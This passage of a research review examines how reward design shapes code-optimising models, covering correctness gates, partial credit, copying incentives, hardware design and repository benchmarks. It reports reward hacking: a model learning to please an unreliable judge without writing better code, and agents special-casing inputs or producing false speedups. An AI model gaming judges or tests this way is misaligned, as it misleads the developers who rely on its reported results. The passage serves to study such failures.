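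Chambon and colleagues interpret the additive and jointly trained models as compromises between a correct model and a fast one. They suggest that the additive reward did slightly better than joint training because each advantage reflected both correctness and speed. In the table, however, the additive reward did better only with pass-or-fail scores. With graded scores, joint training was slightly ahead at every threshold, although the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

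### Paying wrong programs for the tests they pass

A reward can also give partial credit for correctness while still withholding all credit for speed until every test passes. Wei and colleagues compared such a reward with the simpler speedup reward on their assembly programs. The reward with partial credit was:

- −1, if the program does not compile;
- the share of tests passed, if it compiles but fails at least one test;
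- 1 + α × speedup, if it passes every test.

Here α is a constant that sets the weight of speed. The simpler reward was the speedup alone, behind the strict gate.

| Reward | Programs passing every test | Mean speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.0% | 1.10 |
| With partial credit | 94.5% | 1.38 |
| Speedup only, with strict gate | 96.0% | 1.47 |

The later *SuperCoder* paper gives a speedup of 1.46 for the simpler reward. The two rewards differ in correctness by only three programs out of 200. The difference in speed is more substantial, and pass rates don't explain it, because the average speedup among passing programs alone is about 1.40 with partial credit and 1.49 without it.

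Wei and colleagues argue that correctness was not the main obstacle, because the starting model already passed every test on 61 per cent of programs. Rewarding speed directly therefore gave the model more useful guidance.

The formula also added little incentive to take risks. With α at 5, a copy earns 6, a correct program with a speedup of 1.5 earns 8.5, and a program that fails one of nine tests earns 0.89. Attempting the speedup therefore needs a 67 per cent chance of success to match the copy's reward on average, the same as under the simpler reward. If the failed attempt does not compile, the required chance rises to 74 per cent. Partial credit raised the reward for a near miss, but the formula also raised the reward for a safe copy, and the two changes cancelled out.

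Raising α to 10 leaves the break-even probability for a near miss at 67 per cent, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that changing α had a negligible effect. Their experiment shows that this form of partial credit did not help a model that was already fairly reliable. It is weaker evidence about rewards that make near misses much more valuable relative to copies.

### The slow programs in Afterburner

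Chambon and colleagues also point to an earlier additive reward, which improved efficiency but increased the share of programs slower than every human solution. Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, had trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to revise its own programs, using measurements of run time and memory. They tested it on 300 LeetCode problems. Converting their percentages into numbers of programs gives the following results for run time:

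| Result | Original Qwen model | Trained model, after eight rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Faster than every human solution | 2 | 24 |
| Within the human range | 81 | 139 |
| Slower than every human solution | 1 | 22 |
| Failed at least one test | 216 | 115 |

Chambon and colleagues report that the share of programs slower than every human solution rose from 0.33 to 7.33 per cent. Part of the increase comes from solving more problems, since only programs that pass their tests can be counted as slow. But even among correct programs, the slow share rose from about 1 to 12 per cent. The share faster than every human solution rose by a similar amount, from about 2 to 13 per cent.

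These results are poor evidence against paying wrong programs for speed, because Afterburner did not do so. Its reward was:

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × efficiency

Du and colleagues set the efficiency score to 0 for any program that failed its tests. The correctness score depended on whether the program the model received already worked. Repairing a broken program scored 1, and keeping a working one correct scored 0.5. Leaving a broken program broken scored −0.5, and breaking a working one scored −1. The efficiency score rose with the fraction of run time saved and levelled off for large changes.

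If the format is correct, a copy of a working program earns 0.45, a correct version that is twice as fast earns about 0.59, and a failed rewrite earns −0.30. Attempting the twofold speedup therefore has a higher expected reward than copying only if the chance of success is above about 84 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under a gated reward equal to the speedup. Although the formula is a sum, it discourages risky rewrites more than the simple gate does.

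The way the reward treats slow programs is a more plausible cause of the slow results. A repaired program receives a reward of at least 0.40, even with the worst possible efficiency score, while one that remains broken receives −0.05. Training could therefore reinforce very slow repairs. Du and colleagues instead attribute the slow programs to wider exploration, which would also explain why the model wrote a larger number of exceptionally fast ones. Their comparison can't separate these two causes, or the effect of training from that of eight rounds of revision.

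### Side rewards without a gate

Fan and colleagues provide a cleaner test of a gate, although their extra reward was for reasoning and they did not measure program speed. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to write its reasoning before its code. A second model, which served as a judge, scored the reasoning from 0 to 1. They compared three ways of using this score:

- The strict version added it only if the program passed every test.
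- The soft version multiplied it by the share of tests passed before adding it.
- The ungated version always added it.

Over the first 500 training steps, the strict version performed best on the LiveCodeBench problems and the ungated version worst. The soft version resembles the looser rule in the network example, because a program that passes most of its tests gets most of the extra reward.

In the ungated run, the average reasoning score approached 1 within 50 steps while the model's ability to solve problems stagnated. The model had apparently learned to write reasoning that the judge scored highly without writing better programs. Under the strict gate, the reasoning score rose gradually and the code improved with it.

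The judge was far from reliable. When Fan and colleagues gave it pairs of good and flawed reasoning, it picked the good one 62.6 per cent of the time, where guessing would get 50 per cent. A clock is harder to manipulate than a judge of this kind, so speed rewards may be less vulnerable in that respect. But a program that does no work gets an excellent time even when the clock is accurate.

The extra reward still helped when it was gated. Across several coding benchmarks, the model trained with the gated reasoning reward averaged 58.5 per cent, compared with 54.9 per cent for one trained without it. When every program in a group passes, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score, but a gated extra reward can still give them different scores.

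In the practitioner's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) also recommends checking each part of the reward and adding a correctness gate if the reward rises while results on separate tests get worse. The book describes one run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Its advice on gates comes from training a model to use a search tool, so it supports the general principle more than any specific claim about fast code.

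### When almost every program fails

Verma also recommends partial credit when the reward stays at zero, and that situation is the best argument for loosening the gate. If each rollout has a 0.1 per cent chance of being correct, a group of 16 contains at least one correct program only 1.6 per cent of the time. The other groups provide no learning signal under a strict gate. Credit for individual tests would at least give a program that handles some inputs a higher reward than one that handles none.

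The assembly experiment was a poor setting for this remedy because most of the starting model's programs were already correct. A harder version of the task would have suited it better. When Wei and colleagues removed the compiler's assembly code from the prompt and left only the C source, the same starting model produced no programs that compiled on any of the 200 evaluation tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed every test on 16.0 per cent of tasks, down from 58.5 per cent with the assembly code.

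Wei and colleagues did not train a model on this harder version. Their partial-credit formula would probably not have helped the Qwen model much, because nearly every program would have earned −1 for failing to compile. Partial credit helps a model only if its programs already earn different scores. Otherwise, training has to start with something else, such as examples of working programs.

Fan and colleagues also tried a reward that penalised some failures more than others. A program earned 1 for passing every test, −0.3 for a wrong answer, −0.6 for a crash and −1 for failing to compile. After 400 training steps, the model solved 24.1 per cent of LiveCodeBench problems, up from 18.1, and adding the gated reasoning reward raised this to 27.1. The researchers did not compare the graded penalties with a plain pass-or-fail reward over the same number of training steps, so the value of the partial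 credit is uncertain.

The other experiments with partial credit are not encouraging. Baronio and colleagues rewarded kernels for compiling, but this did not reliably lead to correct ones. *Correctness vs Efficiency* judged speed by time limits and gave credit for successive input sizes, but training still replaced slow programs with wrong ones.

The staged reward in *KernelZero* makes speed credit harder to earn, while the argument for partial credit is that it should become easier to earn. None of these experiments rewarded near misses at first and then withdrew that reward as the model improved, so temporarily loosening the gate could still help.

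A reward can also set too strict a speed requirement. In some runs, Chambon and colleagues gave each test its own time limit, based on how long human programs took to pass it. So many groups earned identical rewards that training became too slow, and they stopped after 5,000 steps. The version with the tightest limits scored 31.0 at p100 and 10.8 at p30, compared with 40.9 and 16.1 at the same point in training for a reward based on a program's overall rank among human solutions. An easier speed requirement can therefore restore the learning signal without rewarding incorrect programs for speed.

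The need for partial credit also depends on the task. A model may fail to write any correct program when it starts from a problem statement or must replace PyTorch operators with its own kernels. But in an ordinary rewriting task, the prompt already contains a correct program that the model can copy. The model still needs to find a correct program that is faster, and credit for passing more tests does not directly help it do that.

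Where partial credit is necessary, rewarding tests passed is safer than rewarding speed. In the network example, the program that always prints "no" would still earn 95 per cent of the test credit, but it would gain nothing from finishing instantly. Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" tests would reduce its credit to 50 per cent. A program that leaves out a rare case would still earn most of the credit unless enough of the tests included that case.

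## Evidence from hardware design and software repositories

If a correctness gate favours safe answers in general, a model should tend to copy when its prompt contains a working program and to write conventional, inefficient programs when it starts from a specification. Chip design allows a comparison of these two cases, because some researchers give the model a working circuit and others give it only a specification. Errors are also harder to catch in chip design, and each measurement takes longer. Work on whole software repositories has the same difficulties, and most of its evidence comes from agents whose developers have not published their training rewards.

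### How engineers measure a circuit

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog. Register-transfer level (RTL) code specifies how data moves between small storage elements, called registers, at each tick of a clock. A testbench, the hardware counterpart of a test suite, feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and checks its outputs. Synthesis software turns the code into logic gates, which engineers use to estimate the circuit's power consumption, its area on the chip and its delay, the time a signal needs to cross the slowest path. All three should be low, but reducing one often increases another. Researchers commonly multiply them into a single score, where lower is better.

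Synthesising one candidate takes minutes to hours, according to *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues, 2026). Synthesis software also optimises the design, so code that looks different can become the same circuit. *PRISM* (Abdollahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) notes that many differences between model-written designs are stylistic, such as an extra temporary wire. A design that scores exactly the same as the original may therefore be a copy, a cosmetic edit or a serious rewrite that the software reduced to the same gates.

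### Designs written from a specification

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ChipSeek*, trained four models of about seven billion parameters to write Verilog from a description in words. Each training task had a reference design that the model did not see. A new design earned credit for power, delay and area only if it compiled, passed every test and could be synthesised. The score for each measure was:

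score = reference design's value ÷ new design's value

A working design earns 1 for matching the reference's power or 2 for halving it, plus a separate reward for correctness. If correctness and power counted equally, the totals would be 2 and 3. Assuming a failed design earns nothing, an attempt to halve the power would then need a 67 per cent chance of working to equal the expected reward for matching the reference.

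The incentive varies between groups because *ChipSeek* standardises each score separately within a group before adding them. Suppose four of eight rollouts fail and the other four match the reference. Before weighting, each matching design then gets an advantage of +1 for correctness and +1 for efficiency. When no rollout beats the reference, training therefore reinforces conventional designs for both correctness and efficiency.

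Chen and colleagues tested the models on RTLLM, a benchmark of circuits with human-written designs. The table gives the share of problems solved within five attempts and the average product of energy, delay and area for the correct designs. The product is scaled so that the human design has a value of 1, and lower values are better.

| Starting model | Solved before training | Solved after training | Cost before | Cost after |
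|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 43% | 77% | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 57% | 75% | 2.65 | 0.84 |
| CodeQwen | 39% | 73% | 2.56 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 57% | 84% | 1.04 | 0.88 |

Some of the change in cost may come from the newly solved problems, since only correct designs count towards it. A second experiment better isolates the effect of the cost reward. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder without that reward, the share of designs that passed fell only from 71.4 to 70.0 per cent, but the cost rose from 0.81 to 1.91, making the working circuits far less efficient than the human ones.

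The prediction therefore holds when the reward excludes cost. When the reward included cost, the models beat the human designs on average despite the strict gate. Chen and colleagues report only averages and extremes, so the share of designs that merely matched the human version is unknown.

Plain code can also be the efficient choice in hardware. For a barrel shifter, a circuit that moves bits left or right, the human designer connected switching blocks by hand. The trained model's code described only the shift, and the synthesis software produced a better circuit from it.

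### Designs with a working circuit in the prompt

*Alpha-RTL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a working reference design and its measured cost, and asks for a design with a lower cost. The reward is 11.1 for a copy, 21.1 for a correct design with half the cost, and 0.1 for a design that compiles but fails its tests. If failed designs still compile, an attempt to halve the cost must succeed about 52 per cent of the time to match the expected reward from copying, and an attempt to cut it by one-fifth must succeed about 81 per cent of the time. Copying is therefore about as attractive as it is under a plain speedup reward.

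The method trains an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each circuit. It uses the objective from Yuksekgonul and colleagues that favours the highest reward, and it puts promising earlier designs back into the prompt. Zhou and colleagues compared the best design from each run with published results from EvolVE, VeriAgent and REvolution, three systems that search for better circuits without training the model. Counting the individual results for the 44 circuits that all four systems completed gives:

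| System | Cheaper than the reference | Same cost | More expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolVE | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| VeriAgent | 25 | 13 | 6 |
| REvolution | 29 | 10 | 5 |
| Alpha-RTL | 38 | 5 | 1 |

Three of Alpha-RTL's 38 improvements were smaller than 10 per cent. It failed to improve five other circuits. No system improved three of those, so they may already be close to optimal, but other systems did improve the remaining two.

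The 18 costs that EvolVE left unchanged show that a system can often fail to improve a design even when no gated training is involved. EvolVE also used a different model, GPT-4o-mini, from Alpha-RTL, so the table cannot show how much training helped. *PRISM* also does not train the model that writes its circuits. It rotates through 15 rewriting strategies, partly to avoid near-duplicate edits.

Some of Alpha-RTL's largest improvements are doubtful. It reduced the score of an 8-bit adder, a product that includes delay, to 1.4 per cent of the reference, but reduced the score of a 16-bit adder only to 87 per cent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their timing software reports zero delay for a few circuits, which distorts the product. The median circuit's score was still about 53 per cent of the reference.

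Another experiment tested parts of the method on a unit from the XuanTie C910, an industrial processor core. Each setting had 3,200 rollouts. "Cost" means area multiplied by delay.

| Training | Puts earlier designs in the prompt | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Objective that favours the highest reward | Yes | 45.3% |
| Expected reward | Yes | 35.7% |
| Objective that favours the highest reward | No | 13.3% |
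| Expected reward | No | No correct design |
| None | No | No correct design |

The last two rows are evidence against a simple version of the prediction. Every prompt contained the working reference, and an exact copy would have passed, yet neither setting produced a single correct design. Training can reinforce copying only after the model has reproduced the reference accurately at least once. In the C++ experiment, by contrast, the model often left the program's speed unchanged even before training began.

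Training on expected reward also did not settle on the reference when the prompt included earlier designs. The objective that favours the highest reward did better, but each result comes from a single run. A later version of the method, which adjusted how strongly it favoured the best rollouts, achieved a 59.4 per cent reduction in one run. Over four runs of each version, its advantage was no larger than the variation between runs.

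Those repeated runs also show a possible sign of copying. In the final 20 steps, all rewards were identical within about half of the groups, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of these groups repeated one circuit and how many failed.

The tests for this unit compared each new circuit with the original on about 1,050 inputs, including many edge cases, but the unit's 49 input bits allow about 560 trillion combinations. Zhou and colleagues describe the saving as a claim of functional equivalence, but passing these tests does not prove that the circuits are equivalent.

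### Rewarding circuits that add something new

Takeshita and colleagues provide the clearest hardware evidence of copying. Their model writes a series of circuits for one specification, to give an engineer a varied set to choose from, such as a low-power circuit or a small one. The first prompt contains only the specification, and each later prompt also lists the working circuits found so far, with their power, delay and area.

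Their reward measures how much a new circuit adds to the set. Each circuit gets three scores, one each for power, delay and area, equal to the reference value divided by its own value. These scores are the sides of a box, and the set's value is the volume that all its boxes cover together:

reward = 1 + volume added, if the circuit passes its tests; otherwise 0.

Suppose the set contains one circuit that matches the reference, with scores of 1 for power, delay and area. A repeat adds no volume and earns 1. A new circuit with half the power, the same delay and twice the area scores 2, 1 and 0.5. Its box has a volume of 1, but the existing box already covers half of that, so the new circuit adds 0.5 and earns 1.5. Its break-even probability is 67 per cent. If the reward were 1 plus the product of the three scores, the repeat and the new circuit would both earn 2, and no risk of failure would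 be worth taking.

The researchers trained two models with this reward and with two simpler ones, using the same prompts. One simpler reward depended only on passing the tests, and the other added the product of the scores. They also trained a version with the product reward on prompts without earlier circuits. The table shows how much of the best known volume each model covered on 45 new problems, after one round and after ten.

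| Training reward | 3B model, 1 round | 3B model, 10 rounds | 7B model, 1 round | 7B model, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 19.1% | 23.1% | 38.4% |
| Passing + product, no earlier circuits in training | 10.4% | 18.0% | 23.5% | 37.8% |
| Passing only | 15.5% | 19.2% | 28.4% | 33.5% |
| Passing + product | 17.2% | 21.6% | 27.7% | 32.0% |
| Passing + volume added | 22.9% | 32.4% | 26.7% | 43.2% |

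With either simpler reward, models that had seen earlier circuits during training often produced only one distinct circuit in a whole series. Takeshita and colleagues show the average number of distinct circuits only in a chart, so the exact rate of repetition is unavailable. The effect is still visible in the larger model's coverage, which rose by 15.3 percentage points over ten rounds before training but by only 4.3 points after training with the product reward.

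The version trained without earlier circuits kept about as much variety as the untrained model. This supports the idea that models learn to copy when their training prompts contain something worth copying. But that version was also trained on 889 problems, compared with 78 for the others, so the prompts were not the only difference.

All of these runs included a KL penalty of the same strength. It did not prevent repetition, though a stronger one might have. Takeshita and colleagues also tried penalising repeats directly, but avoiding an exact repeat is easier than finding a useful alternative. The model repeated itself less but still covered less volume than the model rewarded for adding to the set.

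### How repository benchmarks score a patch

In a repository task, an agent receives a whole codebase and an example of something that runs slowly. The agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code over many steps. It submits a set of edits, called a patch. Since the code already works, an empty patch is equivalent to an exact copy.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks built from improvements developers made to 10 codebases. The agent sees a performance test, and the evaluation runs all the task's tests, which measure speed and compare outputs with the original code's. A patch succeeds if it is correct and achieves at least 95 per cent of the human speedup. The benchmark combines speedups across tests with a harmonic mean, so that one huge gain doesn't hide a slowdown. For example, speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 on two tests have a geometric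 mean of 10 but a harmonic mean of 0.2.

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) collects 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. It uses each library's own unit tests to check correctness and a separate workload to measure speed. The agent must find the relevant unit tests itself. Its score is its patch's speedup divided by that of the expert's patch.

If the expert made the workload five times as fast and the agent made it 1.2 times as fast, the agent scores 0.24. An empty patch scores 0.2, and so does a patch that fails a test. A failed ambitious rewrite therefore scores no lower than doing nothing, and a minor edit scores only slightly higher. Agents may still behave cautiously because of how their developers trained them.

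Chambon and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote correct patches for 81 per cent of SWE-fficiency tasks but achieved only 4.1 per cent of the expert speedup. The 2026 version of the benchmark paper reports 11.6 per cent for that model and 22.5 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. By June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* page listed a score of 34.8 per cent for MiniMax M3, measured by the model's developer.

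Scores on GSO have also risen. The best model in the original paper, Claude 4.0, succeeded on fewer than 5 per cent of tasks, although its patches were correct on 70 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25 per cent, according to a winter update from the benchmark's team (GSO, 2025). Shetty and Jain (2025) examined patches that had passed the correctness tests and found that some apparent successes were false speedups.

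SWE-fficiency's overall score is a harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the worst results, so its percentages do not describe a typical patch. If an agent matched the expert on nine tasks and reached 1 per cent of the expert speedup on a tenth, its overall score would be about 9 per cent. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) calculates that the ten worst tasks carry between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of the weight in the submissions it examined.

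The same audit covered ten public submissions for each of 450 tasks from the two benchmarks. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 85.3 per cent of tasks, and at least one beat the original code on 99.8 per cent. These figures count the best of ten submissions, which is a much easier test than succeeding with a single patch.

### Small and misplaced edits

Ma and colleagues describe a "convenience bias" in the patches they examined. Agents preferred small edits that gave an easy local speedup, often for one kind of input, while experts changed the structure that made the code slow. Shetty and colleagues similarly found agents changing compiler settings or adding a shortcut for particular inputs, which they call "lazy optimisation". The prompt for these tasks, reproduced on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, includes an instruction not to optimise only for the inputs in the example.

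These patches resemble the GPU kernels that replaced only an easy operation. But many other failures had causes other than caution. Claude 3.5 made large changes after exploring little of the codebase, and often changed the wrong part. OpenAI's o4-mini explored more but avoided low-level code. With ten attempts per task, it succeeded on 21.4 per cent of the tasks that needed only Python and 4.0 per cent of those that needed other languages.

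Shetty and colleagues also gave o4-mini descriptions of the human solution, including which files to change, but its success rate with a single attempt reached only 5.7 per cent. Finding the right place to edit was therefore only part of the problem, since the model often failed to make the change even with a description of the solution.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) compared seven combinations of models and the agent software around them on 12 tasks. Changing the software could substantially alter which tasks the same model sped up, even when its average speedup stayed similar. Each result came from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

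Agents trained mainly to keep tests passing would probably write small patches, but so would agents that cannot find the bottleneck or cannot rewrite the code around it. Developers have mostly not disclosed the rewards they used, and these benchmarks test finished agents without comparing them before and after reinforcement learning. The patches therefore fit the pattern seen in smaller programs, but they do not show that a gated reward caused it.
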